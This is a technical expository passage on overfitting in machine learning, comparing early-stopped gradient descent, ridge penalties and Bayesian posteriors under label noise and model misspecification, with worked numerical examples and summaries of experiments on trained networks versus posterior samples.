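The proof relies on a simple property of the path. Let L be the training loss and u any fixed vector of weights. For small enough steps from zero,

‖w_t − u‖² ≤ ‖u‖² + 2ηt·(L(u) − L(w_t)).

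As long as the training loss of w_t is above that of u, the last term is negative, so the distance from w_t to u is less than ‖u‖. Gradient descent can therefore match the training loss of u with weights at most about twice as long as u. Keeping the weights short limits how much noise they can fit.

Low logistic loss also gives good probabilities and labels. Wu and colleagues define the calibration error as the average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities of the label +1. They show that

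excess classification error ≤ 2·√(calibration error) ≤ √2·√(excess logistic loss).

All three quantities therefore go to zero with suitable early stopping.

The validation loss seen rising earlier keeps growing, and at convergence the logistic loss on new data is infinite. The calibration error also stays above exp(−C·s), where s is the standard deviation of the true score and C is a constant, because the predicted probabilities go to 0 or 1 and the true ones do not. An input whose true probability is 0.8 contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 to the average if the prediction goes to 1, and 0.8² = 0.64 if it goes to 0. In the simulated problem, the calibration error at convergence would be about 0.10 even if the direction of the weights were exactly right.

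### Interpolation can need exponentially more examples

Poor calibration comes from the length of the weights, but Wu and colleagues describe a class of problems in which the predicted labels are also poor. The true score depends on k independent components of the input, n is at least of order k·ln k, and the number of input directions is about n·ln n. They state that every interpolating classifier then has an excess classification error of at least a constant divided by √(ln n). With early stopping, the number of examples needed for a given excess error grows only polynomially as that error shrinks.

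A rough calculation shows where such a bound comes from. Starting from w*, one can fit the wrong labels by adding weight on the irrelevant components. The smallest addition that does this tilts the classifier by an angle of about √(n/d), where d is the number of directions. The excess error grows as the square of this angle, because labels close to the true boundary are nearly random. Some interpolating classifier therefore has an excess error of order n/d, or 1/ln n. This is smaller than the stated bound when n is large, so the square root in that bound looks too strong.

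*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) proves a lower bound with the 1/ln n rate in a related model, where the inputs form two Gaussian clusters and noise flips each label with a fixed probability. Even with the slower rate, the number of examples needed still grows exponentially, because halving 1/ln n requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a thousand to a million.

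An important limitation of this comparison is that the number of features grows with the number of examples, so the larger dataset also has more features. With a fixed number of features, enough noisy examples would make the data inseparable, and no classifier could interpolate them. With many more than n·ln n features, the lower bound n/d shrinks faster and no longer rules out benign overfitting.

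Buna and colleagues also prove that, for many input distributions, no method improves on the worst-case excess error of early stopping by more than a constant factor. If the eigenvalues of the covariance fall as i^(−2a) with a > 1/2, this error falls as n^(−2a/(2a+1)), where n is the number of examples. For a = 1, eight times as many examples reduce the excess error to a quarter.

Neither stopping rule can be used as stated, because each depends on weights that are unknown in practice. Wu and colleagues stop when the training loss matches that of the true weights or a truncated version of them, and Buna and colleagues stop when the weights are four times as long as the best ones. The theorems show that a good stopping time exists. According to Buna and colleagues, stopping rules based on the data are best understood for regression, where training and testing use the same loss. Practitioners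 can choose a stopping time using held-out examples, but these theorems do not establish how much accuracy they lose by doing so.

### A noise term in the likelihood

Posterior weighting can avoid fitting the noise without stopping early. If the likelihood says that outputs have Gaussian noise of variance σ², and each weight has a Gaussian prior with variance s², the posterior mean minimises

Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² + (σ²/s²)·‖w‖².

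This is ridge regression, with λ = σ²/(n·s²) in the earlier notation. For the input (1, 2) with output 5, setting σ and s to 1 gives the earlier ridge solution, (0.83, 1.67). It predicts 4.17, which is closer to the true average output of 4 than the 5 predicted by the interpolating solutions. With the noise term, the posterior standard deviation of the average output at the training input is 0.91 instead of 0.

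The predictions can converge even if the assumed noise variance is wrong. In the kernel analysis of Mallinar and colleagues, adding any fixed positive penalty to the sum of squared errors makes the fit benign. However, the posterior uncertainty still depends on the assumed σ.

In classification, the noise rate assumed in the likelihood determines how much posterior weight a classifier gains by fitting one more training label. If each label has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the weight is multiplied by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and if labels are never wrong, the factor is infinite. At the 10 percent rate, a complicated classifier that fits one odd label that a simple classifier misses has the higher posterior probability only if its prior probability is more than a ninth as large.

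Logistic loss already allows for noise of this kind, because it is the negative log of a likelihood in which any label can be wrong. The weights grow forever because there is no prior. With a Gaussian prior, the most probable weights minimise the total logistic loss plus ‖w‖²/(2s²), and they are finite even on separable data. Wu and colleagues note that their upper bounds for early stopping carry over to these penalised weights if the penalty has the right strength. A single set of weights can therefore achieve vanishing excess loss without averaging over the posterior.

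### Randomly drawn networks that fit every label

A noise-free posterior over neural networks must fit every wrong label, but it may do so in many ways. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) analyse one draw from such a posterior in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*. Their networks take binary inputs, and the weights and unit outputs are 0 or 1. A smaller "teacher" network supplies the true labels, and noise flips a share ε of them. The learner draws its parameters uniformly at random from the settings that fit the training set, which makes it a Gibbs classifier with a uniform prior over parameters.

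If the flips are independent of the inputs, the expected error on new noisy labels approaches

2ε(1 − ε).

For ε = 10 percent, this is 18 percent, while the lowest possible error is 10 percent. Measured against clean labels, the error is ε, which matches the one-for-one relation in the 2022 experiments. If the flips can depend on the inputs, the limit is at most 1 − 2^(−H(ε)), where H(ε) is the entropy of a flip in bits. This is about 28 percent for ε = 10 percent.

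The proof constructs a network that computes the teacher's labels and stores the flips using about H(ε) binary weights per example. At ε = 10 percent and 10,000 examples, the flips take about 4,700 weights, close to the minimum. A large network can implement this solution in many ways, because switching off any spare units lets their incoming weights take any values. Harel and colleagues prove the same limits for the smallest network that fits the data, so strictly preferring small networks does not remove the harm from the noise either.

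The theorem applies only to networks with at least 16 layers, most of which have more than about n^(3/4) units, where n is the number of examples. It also requires n to be much larger than the square of the input dimension but small enough that inputs rarely repeat.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the approach to ReLU networks with continuous weights. If a share ε of the labels is corrupted, they bound the error rate on new inputs by roughly W·ε, where W is the network's width. The result covers more realistic networks but is much weaker. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound reaches 100 percent, and so guarantees nothing, for a network of width 100 with 1 percent of the labels corrupted. The W·ε bound also holds only for a limited range of sample sizes, beyond which the bound slowly grows.

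### Averaging helps in a different way from admitting noise

A posterior with a noise term differs from gradient descent run to convergence in two ways, since it averages and it admits noise. The regression example with 100 examples and 200 weak features separates the two effects. With a standard Gaussian prior on the weights, the excess errors are roughly:

| Likelihood | Posterior mean | One posterior draw |
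|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 1 | 0.12 | 0.92 |

Gradient descent from zero reaches the posterior mean that assumes noise-free labels. It does worse than the posterior mean that accounts for noise (1.0 against 0.12) only because it fits the noise.

Averaging can help more for the binary networks. The theorem of Harel and colleagues concerns single draws, which err on 10 percent of clean labels when ε is 10 percent. The bound behind the theorem implies that these draws mostly err on different inputs, so a vote among them can help. It would not help if they all erred on the same inputs, as copies of a nearest-neighbour rule would. By the bound, a network drawn from the prior fits all n labels with probability at least about 2^(−n·H(ε)). This probability is also the product of the probabilities that the posterior gives to each label after seeing the earlier examples.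 The posterior's average log loss is therefore at most about H(ε) bits per label, and no predictor can do better when the flips are independent.

To achieve this, the posterior must give the clean label a probability close to 1 − ε at most new inputs, for most training-set sizes up to n. About 90 percent of the draws then agree on the clean label, and their majority vote is almost always right, although every network fits all the wrong training labels. The prior has the same effect as a noise term because it includes many networks that follow a simple rule with exceptions in different places. In the regression example, however, fitting the noise moves the centre of the posterior, so averaging the draws does not remove the error.

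Averaging can therefore replace an explicit noise term when the prior already spreads exceptions widely, but not in general. It is also much harder, since Madhow and Wang point out that sampling uniformly from the networks that fit the data is infeasible. Early stopping and a ridge penalty get most of the benefit from a single solution by not fitting the noise.

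## Misspecified models: when the truth lies outside the class

In a misspecified model class, a learner that returns one member can do no better than the best member of the class. Gradient descent and posterior weighting usually both approach that member when the examples greatly outnumber the parameters and training uses the loss that matters for prediction. A model large enough to interpolate can converge to a worse member, and more data do not correct the error.

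### With many examples, both methods approach the best in class

Suppose the truth is y = x², the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the model is w·x. No single w fits two different nonzero inputs, so gradient descent converges to the w with the lowest squared loss on the examples, Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ². As the number of examples grows, this ratio approaches (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75, the best w in the class. If the inputs were uniform between 0 and 2, the best w would be 1.5.

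For posterior weighting, the measure of "best" is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from the true distribution p* to a model distribution p is the average, over data from p*, of

log( p*(y | x) / p(y | x) ).

The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions agree. It equals the expected log loss of p (the average of −log p(y | x)) minus the expected log loss of the truth. The member with the smallest KL divergence is therefore the best in class under log loss.

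Suppose a class allows only two probabilities for the label +1, 0.6 and 0.9, while the true probability is 0.8. The KL divergence from the true distribution is 0.092 for 0.6 and 0.044 for 0.9, so 0.9 is closer. If both have equal prior probability, the log posterior odds in favour of 0.9 grow by 0.047 per example on average. After 100 examples, the posterior can still favour 0.6 by chance. After 10,000, the log odds are about 470, with a standard deviation of about 70, and practically all the posterior probability is on 0.9, even though the true probability is 0.8.

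Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a general version of this result. They require the prior to give enough probability to members whose KL divergence is close to the minimum. They also limit the complexity of the class, measured by how many sets it takes to cover the members at a given distance from the best one. The posterior then concentrates around the KL-closest member at a rate that these two conditions determine. In regression, for example, a posterior that assumes Gaussian noise can still concentrate around the true regression function when the noise is not Gaussian.

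Gradient descent on log loss and the Bayesian posterior normally approach the same member of the class, the one closest to the truth in KL divergence, because the average log loss on the training set estimates that divergence up to a constant. This member may not be the best under another loss, such as classification error. If the true probability of +1 is 0.45 and the class allows only 0.1 and 0.55, the KL-closest member is 0.55. It predicts +1 and is right 45 percent of the time, while 0.1 predicts −1 and is right 55 percent of the time.

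Misspecification also affects how fast the learner approaches the best model in the class. *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2020) gives the excess log loss of the maximum-likelihood estimate, which gradient descent reaches, as about d_eff/(2n) for n samples. d_eff equals the number of parameters d if the model is well specified, but can be arbitrarily large otherwise. For example, if a linear model assumes a noise variance of 1 and the actual variance is 4, d_eff is 4d. The posterior in that model is also overconfident, because its standard deviation is half the typical error of its mean.

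### When only part of the data is separable

In logistic regression, some examples may conflict while the model can fit others ever more closely. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, show that gradient descent handles the two groups separately. Some direction ū gives every example in the first group a score on the correct side of zero and every example in the second group a score of exactly zero. On the second group, the loss has a unique finite minimum v̄ within the span of the inputs. Gradient descent follows the ray

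v̄ + r·ū, with r growing forever.

The published version of this work, *The implicit bias of gradient descent on nonseparable data* (2019), identifies ū as the maximum-margin direction for the separable group. The distance to the finite part v̄ shrinks at least as fast as (log t)²/√t, while the error in direction shrinks much more slowly, at the rate log log t/log t. If all the data are separable, v̄ is zero and the result reduces to that of Soudry and colleagues.

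Suppose the input (1, 0) appears four times, with three labels +1 and one −1, and the input (0, 1) appears twice, both times with the label +1. The first weight converges to log 3, which gives a predicted probability of 75 percent at (1, 0), matching the training frequency. The second weight grows without limit, so the predicted probability at (0, 1) approaches 100 percent, based on only two examples. If the true probability there were also 75 percent, both labels would be +1 56 percent of the time. With a standard Gaussian prior, the most probable second weight is about 0.67, which gives a probability of 66 percent.

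More data usually solve the problem in a model of fixed size. If the label −1 is possible at (0, 1), it eventually appears in the data, and the second weight then has a finite optimum too.

### Interpolating models give some examples more influence than others

Larger models can fit the training data exactly even though no member of the class is correct. In *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, Shamir (2022) works out which member the minimum-norm solution approaches in that case. He assumes each input has two parts. The head is a fixed number of coordinates with any distribution. The tail is a very large number of coordinates in which any two inputs are nearly perpendicular. Like the weak features that made overfitting benign in well-specified models, the tail lets the model memorize each training output with little effect on new predictions.

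Let hᵢ be the head of input i, let v be the weights on the head, and suppose the tails are exactly perpendicular. The head predicts v·hᵢ, and the tail must supply the remaining yᵢ − v·hᵢ. The shortest tail weights that do so for one example have length |yᵢ − v·hᵢ| / ‖tailᵢ‖, because a longer tail needs a smaller weight to produce the same output. The contributions of different examples are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up. The minimum-norm solution therefore minimises

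‖v‖² + Σ (yᵢ − v·hᵢ)² / ‖tailᵢ‖².

As the number of examples grows, the sum dominates the first term. The head weights converge to the solution of a weighted regression in which each example has the weight 1/‖tail‖². Memorizing an example with a long tail adds little to the weight norm, so such examples have little influence on the head weights, which determine new predictions.

If the model is well specified, so that the average output is v*·h for every input, any positive weights lead to v*. The weights also cancel if all tails have the same length, or if the tails average to zero and are independent of the heads and outputs. The minimum-norm solution then approaches the best in class even when the model is misspecified. The weighting becomes a problem when the linear model is wrong and the tail length is related to its error.

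Shamir gives an example in which the minimum-norm solution puts no weight, in the limit, on the only useful feature. That feature, the head x, is uniform between −a and a, the output is exp(x), and the squared length of the tail is approximately exp(x) too. For a = 1, the best predictor in the class has a slope of about 1.10 and an expected squared error of 1.41. The minimum-norm solution's slope converges to zero, which gives an error of 1.81. The covariance of the inputs meets the usual conditions for benign overfitting, so those conditions alone don't guarantee good predictions.

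The theorem requires many more dimensions than earlier results on linear regression do. For Gaussian tails, n³·log d must be small compared with d, so 100 examples require well over ten million dimensions. Shamir did not try to find the smallest sufficient number of dimensions.

### A worked example with two tail lengths

This calculation applies Shamir's formula to a simpler case that is not in his paper. The head is a constant feature equal to 1. Half the inputs have a squared tail length of 1 and an output of 2. The other half have a squared tail length of 4 and an output of 0. The tail directions are random and independent of the output.

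The best in class uses only the constant feature and predicts the average output, 1. The minimum-norm solution weights the first group by 1 and the second by 1/4, so it converges to

(1·2 + ¼·0) / (1 + ¼) = 1.6.

With n examples split equally between the groups, the exact prediction is n/(1 + 0.625n) when the tails are perpendicular. This is 1.14 for 4 examples, 1.38 for 10 and 1.57 for 100. Here more data move the solution away from the best in class, because the ‖v‖² term held the prediction down when there were fewer examples.

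A Gaussian posterior without noise has the minimum-norm solution as its mean, so it also predicts 1.6. To see what a noise term changes, give every weight a prior variance of 1. The tail's contribution to output i then has variance ‖tailᵢ‖² under the prior, and these contributions are independent because the tails are perpendicular. Under the assumed model, each output is the head weight v plus an independent Gaussian term with variance ‖tailᵢ‖² + σ², where σ² is the noise variance. The posterior mean weights each output by the inverse of that variance:

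weight of example i = 1 / (‖tailᵢ‖² + σ²).

For σ² = 4, the weights are 1/5 and 1/8, and the prediction approaches 0.4/0.325, or about 1.23. A larger assumed noise variance makes the weights more equal and brings the prediction closer to 1, provided there are enough examples to outweigh the prior on v.

| Method | Prediction | Expected squared error | Predicted standard deviation, short tail | Predicted standard deviation, long tail |
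|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in class | 1 | 1.00 | none | none |
| Minimum norm | 1.6 | 1.36 | none | none |
| Posterior without noise | 1.6 | 1.36 | 1 | 2 |
| Posterior with noise variance 4 | 1.23 | 1.05 | 2.24 | 2.83 |

The standard deviations are for new outputs. A new input's tail is perpendicular to all the training tails, so the tail's contribution to the output keeps its prior variance however many training examples there are. Without noise, the posterior mean misses the true outputs by 0.4 and 1.6, both less than one predicted standard deviation, so the posterior's spread is a useful warning here.

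If every weight instead has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the noise-free prediction is still 1.6, but the predicted standard deviations shrink to 0.1 and 0.2, so the same errors are now 4 and 8 standard deviations.

One could instead choose the prior and noise variances by maximising the marginal likelihood. With many examples, this gives a prior variance of 0.4 and a noise variance of zero. The predicted standard deviations become 0.63 and 1.26, which match the typical size of the errors, but the prediction remains 1.6. The marginal likelihood favours this solution because its log loss is about 0.11 per example lower than that of predicting 1 everywhere with a noise variance of 1. The more accurate spread more than compensates for the less accurate mean. Choosing the variances by squared error on held-out data would favour a large noise variance and a prediction near 1.

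### Training to zero loss can make the loss function irrelevant

A similar mismatch can occur when all tails have the same length. Training from zero to a perfect fit leads to the minimum-norm solution under both squared and absolute loss. But the best prediction on new data depends on the loss, because the mean minimises expected squared loss and the median minimises expected absolute loss.

Suppose the output is 0 for 90 percent of the examples and 10 for the rest, and the head is again a constant. The best constant under absolute loss is 0, with an expected error of 1. A model that interpolates converges to the mean, 1, with an expected absolute error of 1.8, even if it was trained with absolute loss. Shamir concludes that if overfitting is benign in one regression problem, it is generally not benign in another problem with the same interpolating solution.

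This can make even a well-specified model fail if the model is nonlinear. Take a single unit with z = w·x that outputs z when z is positive and z/2 when z is negative. Suppose the true w is zero and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Fitting an output of +1 requires z = 1, and fitting −1 requires z = −2. The minimum-norm solution fits these values of z, whose average is −0.5, so with a constant head and equal tail lengths it predicts −0.25 on new data instead of 0. Shamir proves that, for every nonlinear unit of this invertible kind, some noise distribution with mean zero causes such an error.

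### Maximum-margin classifiers minimise a squared hinge loss

Classification is more forgiving, because a prediction only needs the correct sign. The maximum-margin problem requires every label times score to be at least 1. If the head alone achieves this for an example, the tail doesn't have to contribute anything. Otherwise the tail must supply the shortfall, 1 − yᵢ(v·hᵢ). With perpendicular tails, the maximum-margin solution therefore minimises

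‖v‖² + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(v·hᵢ))² / ‖tailᵢ‖².

The sum is a weighted squared hinge loss, although training with logistic loss never computes it. Unlike the minimum-norm regression, this loss doesn't penalize the head's scores beyond 1 on the correct side. The argument also works when the maximum-margin and minimum-norm solutions differ.

Minimising this loss tends to put scores on the correct side of zero, but it can fail when tail lengths depend on the labels. Suppose the head is a constant, 60 percent of the labels are +1 with a squared tail length of 4, and 40 percent are −1 with a squared tail length of 1. Dividing each group's share by its squared tail length gives total weights of 0.15 and 0.4, so the head weight converges to (0.15 − 0.4)/(0.15 + 0.4) = −0.45. The classifier labels nearly all new inputs −1 and errs 60 percent of the time, while the best constant label errs 40 percent of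 the time. If the tail lengths were equal, the head weight would converge to 0.2 and the classifier would choose the better label.

Shamir's positive results assume that some classifier on the head separates the data with a margin, and that noise then flips each label with probability p, independently of everything else. The independence requirement excludes the example above. For almost any such data with bounded heads, he proves that the maximum-margin classifier approaches the lowest possible error if p is below some positive threshold. The threshold depends on the distribution, and the theorem does not give its value. The result holds for every p below one half for some symmetric distributions, such as those with two symmetric clusters, one for each label, whose centres lie on one line through the origin.

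### A posterior average can be better than every member of the class

An average of several members can lie outside the class and come closer to the truth than the best single member. In the class with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 give a prediction of 0.8, which is the true probability. The same can happen in logistic regression, because the average of two logistic curves is usually not a logistic curve.

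The standard posterior is not designed to find the best average, and with enough data it puts nearly all its weight on 0.9. But with two members and equal prior probabilities, its total log loss on any sequence of labels is at most log 2, or 0.69, above that of the better member, even if the model is misspecified. This is because the product of its successive predictions is the marginal likelihood, which here is the average of the two members' likelihoods and so at least half the larger one. On 1,000 examples, the excess loss is less than 0.001 per example.

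For smooth, bounded classes with d parameters, Mourtada and Gaïffas describe how this kind of argument gives an excess log loss bound of order d·log n/n for a new example. The bound applies to the average of the posterior predictions made after 0, 1, …, n examples, rather than to the final posterior alone.

In logistic regression, leaving the class can make a large difference. Let R bound the length of the inputs and B the length of the weights. According to Mourtada and Gaïffas, no method that returns a single logistic model can guarantee a better excess loss in general than the smaller of

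BR/√n and d·exp(BR)/n.

For BR = 10, d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 0.1, ignoring constants, while d·log n/n is about 0.009. These are worst-case rates, so a single logistic model may do much better on a particular dataset.

Non-Bayesian methods can also make predictions outside the model class. Mourtada and Gaïffas propose fitting the model twice for each new input, once with the input added to the training data as a positive example and once as a negative one. The method takes the probability each fit assigns to its added label and rescales the two to sum to one. In the example where (0, 1) appeared twice with the label +1, the probabilities are 1 and 1/3, so the prediction is 75 percent instead of 100 percent. They prove that, with a suitable ridge penalty, the method has an excess loss of order (d + B²R²)/n, or about 0.011 in the numerical example, without sampling from a posterior.

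### An average can improve log loss and worsen squared error

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show how averaging can do harm. They toss a fair coin for each example. On heads, the input is uniform between −1 and 1, and the output is Gaussian noise with mean zero. On tails, the input and output are both zero. The learner averages over polynomials of degree 0 to 50, all of which assume the noise has the same variance at every input.

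The correct regression function is zero everywhere. It belongs to the simplest model in the class, which has substantial prior probability, and only the noise assumption is wrong. Yet in the experiments the posterior moves toward higher and higher degrees as the data accumulate, and its average curve has a large squared error. The points at the origin cause this failure, even though they look like easy examples. When the learner trains only on the other points, for which the noise model is correct, it predicts very well.

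The posterior average has a better log loss than any single polynomial in the class. Complicated polynomials with a small noise variance can all pass close to the origin, where half the data lie, and disagree elsewhere. Their average therefore has a predictive distribution that is narrow at the origin and broad away from it. This matches the spread of the data, and no single polynomial in the class can reproduce it. The tail lengths in the worked example likewise gave a better log loss and a worse mean.

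The theorem of Kleijn and van der Vaart requires conditions on the prior and the class, and the 2017 journal version of the work on inconsistency shows that the standard theorems of this kind do not apply to its regression model. The posterior's failure to concentrate near the KL-closest member in these experiments therefore need not contradict the theorem. In a related experiment with one large model of fixed dimension, the posterior does eventually concentrate near the best member, but only after far more examples than it would take with a correct noise model.

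As a remedy, Grünwald and van Ommen propose raising the likelihood to a power η below 1, which makes the posterior follow the data more slowly. Their method chooses η by how well the posterior predicts each example from the earlier ones. In the polynomial example, it selected an η of about 0.4 and predicted much better than the standard posterior. It was hardly worse than the standard posterior when the model was correct. Choosing η by Bayesian methods did not reduce the overfitting nearly enough.

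For Gaussian noise with a fixed variance, raising the likelihood to the power η has the same effect on the posterior as dividing the assumed noise variance by η. In the worked example, η = 0.4 would raise the assumed noise variance from 4 to 10 and lower the prediction from 1.23 to 1.12. The remedy has no effect on a noise-free posterior, because a likelihood of zero stays zero when raised to any positive power.

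The evidence for this failure consists of simulations with an unusual kind of data, and Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to determine whether it happens in real datasets. Their example still shows that posterior weighting can lead away from the right regression function even when the class contains it.

### Predictively oriented posteriors search for the best average

A newer response is to choose the weights of the average by how well the average itself predicts. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, start from a known description of the standard posterior as the solution of an optimisation problem. Among all distributions Q over parameters θ, it minimises

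−Σ ∫ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior).

The first term is the average log loss of members drawn from Q, summed over the examples. The second penalises Q for moving away from the prior. With log loss, the predictively oriented posterior minimises

−Σ log ∫ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q, prior).

Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* that the two loss terms differ only in the order of the logarithm and the integral, so the first scores the members separately and the second scores their average.

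In the class with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, let q be the weight on 0.9. Apart from its prior term, the first objective is linear in q, so it is lowest at an end of the range, here q = 1. The second depends on the averaged probability 0.6 + 0.3q and is lowest when that equals the true probability of 0.8, at q = 2/3. With many examples, the standard posterior concentrates on 0.9, while the predictively oriented posterior permanently keeps a third of its weight on 0.6.

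McLatchie and colleagues distinguish misspecified classes by whether averaging their members can improve prediction. If no average beats the best member, both kinds of posterior approach the same predictions. If some average does, they prove that the new posterior eventually predicts strictly better than the other and approaches the best average, with an excess loss of order log n/√n. If some average equals the truth, the new posterior's predictive intervals also have the correct coverage in the limit. In a well-specified model, their bound allows the new posterior to be worse by an amount of the same order.

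In one of their simulations, the label is always 0 in one quadrant, always 1 in the opposite quadrant, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the other two. Averaging two logistic models, one for each coordinate, can nearly reproduce this pattern, because the models agree in the quadrants with fixed labels and disagree in the quadrants with random labels. With 1,000 examples, the standard posterior concentrated on a single boundary and made overconfident predictions in the random quadrants. The predictively oriented posterior split its weight and came close to the true probabilities.

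They also predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars with a 21-parameter regression model. The standard posterior's intervals were systematically too narrow at nominal levels above 90 percent, and the new posterior had better coverage and lower log loss. In an analysis of 5,988 golf putts, the new posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks. McLatchie and colleagues suggest there may be two groups of golfers. The peaks could also mean that the logistic curve has the wrong shape for all golfers, since an average of curves can compensate for either problem.

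A posterior can give a better predictive distribution without giving a better mean prediction. In the worked example, where the outputs are 2 and 0, suppose the model fits only a constant, with an assumed noise standard deviation of 0.5. The standard posterior concentrates on 1, while the predictively oriented posterior puts about half its weight near 0 and half near 2. Both have a mean of 1 and the same expected squared error, but only the predictively oriented posterior describes the two groups. It still cannot predict which output a given input will have, because the model does not use the tail length.

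These results do not yet cover large interpolating models. The theorems keep the model class fixed as the amount of data grows. For general losses, they also assume that training loss converges to expected loss uniformly over all possible averages, which fails if a model can fit noisy outputs exactly. Computation is another obstacle, because the sampling method updates many parameter settings at once and each update depends on the other settings. McLatchie and colleagues describe simple versions as infeasible in high dimensions.

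The new posterior may be useful sooner as a check on the standard one. Liu and colleagues compute both with nearly the same program and treat a difference between their predictions as evidence of misspecification. They simulate datasets from the fitted model and repeat the comparison to judge how large a difference could arise by chance. In a study that reconstructs underground structure from seismic wave travel times, a visual comparison of the two posteriors distinguished a correct model from models with misplaced sensors. The check is likely to miss errors that no averaging can reduce. For example, if the true probability were 0.95 and the class still allowed only 0.6 and 0.9, both posteriors would settle on 0.9.

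## Experiments: trained networks against posterior samples

On ordinary test images, networks trained by gradient descent match posterior draws in some experiments and clearly beat them in others. The outcome depends on the posterior approximation, the initialization and the number of training examples. On corrupted images, a sampled posterior can do much worse than networks trained by gradient descent, because some of its weights keep the full spread of the prior.

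### How often training and the posterior reach the same function

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) asked whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD) finds each function about as often as sampling from the Bayesian posterior does. To count functions, they treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same even-or-odd labels to a set of 100 test images of MNIST digits. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions under this definition.

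In the main experiment, they trained a million networks on the same 10,000 images from random starts. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. Training stopped after the first pass through the data that ended with no training errors. They then counted how often each function appeared.

They used the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide random networks instead of sampling the posterior of these finite networks. For squared loss, the Gaussian process posterior has an exact formula, so they drew a million functions from it and kept only the signs of the outputs. For cross-entropy loss there is no such formula, so they estimated each function's probability with expectation propagation, which replaces the exact posterior with a Gaussian approximation. They consider these estimates less accurate.

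With squared loss, 913 functions appeared in both samples, accounting for 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the posterior draws. A few tens of them made up 90 percent of each sample. A function's frequencies in the two samples typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average probability of a function is about 10⁻³⁰. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional and recurrent networks, on film reviews, and with several variants of SGD. They conclude that the architecture's prior over functions is the main reason networks predict well, and that the optimizer has only a "second order" effect.

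The experiment shows that SGD and the posterior favour the same tiny set of functions. But two methods can assign probabilities within a factor of ten of each other and still differ greatly in accuracy. Mingard and colleagues report that errors on different test images are roughly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly a product of one factor per image. Suppose a posterior draw mislabels each image with probability 1.61 percent, and a second method does so with twice that probability. The probabilities they assign to any function with five or fewer mistakes then differ by less than a factor of 7. If some images are hard for both methods, the probabilities will also correlate strongly.

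The average errors are therefore more informative than the correlation. SGD averaged 1.88 percent and the posterior 1.61 percent, a difference of about a quarter of an image on this test set. Other training choices had larger effects. With the optimizer AdaGrad and 64 further passes after reaching zero training errors, the average error was 1.53 percent for squared loss and 2.63 percent for cross-entropy loss.

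The comparison also provides little evidence about narrow networks, because the Gaussian process assumes infinite width. Mingard and colleagues mention that Wenzel and others found larger differences in 2020 when they sampled finite networks. The experiment doesn't test the maximum-margin solution either, because each training run stopped as soon as the network fit the labels, and training with logistic loss approaches that solution only much later.

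### One large-margin network against a vote

A single posterior draw is a Gibbs classifier, which usually predicts worse than the posterior vote. In 2021, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether one trained network can replace a vote of many. They trained 501 networks, each with seven layers of width 1,000, to separate even from odd MNIST digits. Each network had to fit its own random targets, which had the correct signs but different sizes. They then trained one more network to fit the labels multiplied by 100.

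The single network's test error closely matched that of the majority vote of the 501 networks, and both errors were lower than the individual networks' average. The single network also performed much like the minimum-norm interpolating function for the corresponding infinitely wide network.

The group's result for kernel interpolation predicts this match, because averaging many fits to such targets gives the same classifier as one fit to the labels. The experiment suggests that the result also holds for wide nonlinear networks.

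The experiment by Bernstein and colleagues does not show that gradient descent samples from the posterior. Gradient descent produced all 501 networks in the vote, so any bias from gradient descent affected both sides of the comparison. They used one dataset and left other datasets and architectures to future work.

### Drawing networks until one fits

A more direct test avoids gradient descent. In "guess and check", researchers draw all the weights at random, keep the network if it fits every training label, and otherwise try again. The networks they keep are exact draws from the noise-free posterior, whatever the width.

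Chiang and others used this method in 2023 to support the volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that predict well occupy far more of the parameter space than those that predict badly. If this is true, almost any method that fits the data will probably find a good solution. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that this hypothesis makes similar predictions to the idea that SGD approximates a Bayesian sampler, because networks usually start from uniform or Gaussian random weights.

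Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced much of the reported similarity to the starting weights. They used 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 small convolutional networks by each method:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, starting weights uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
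| SGD, standard smaller starting weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and others had used the large starting weights, which make the scores very large. Once the network labels every training image correctly, the logistic loss is therefore almost flat, and training practically stops at the first solution it finds. At a score of 20, the slope of the loss is about 2·10⁻⁹. The scale of the starting weights does not affect guess and check, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without bias terms does not change its labels.

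Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had already found. These networks fit all the training labels, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. So part of SGD's advantage in this experiment comes from training after it first reaches zero training errors, as one would expect if logistic loss keeps widening the margin. The trained networks had wider estimated margins than the random ones, although this correlation alone does not prove that the margins caused the better accuracy.

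Guess and check is only practical for tiny training sets. If a network's predictions were coin flips, it would fit 16 labels once in 65,536 tries and 32 labels once in about 4.3 billion. Peleg and Hein therefore used only two classes and at most 32 training images.

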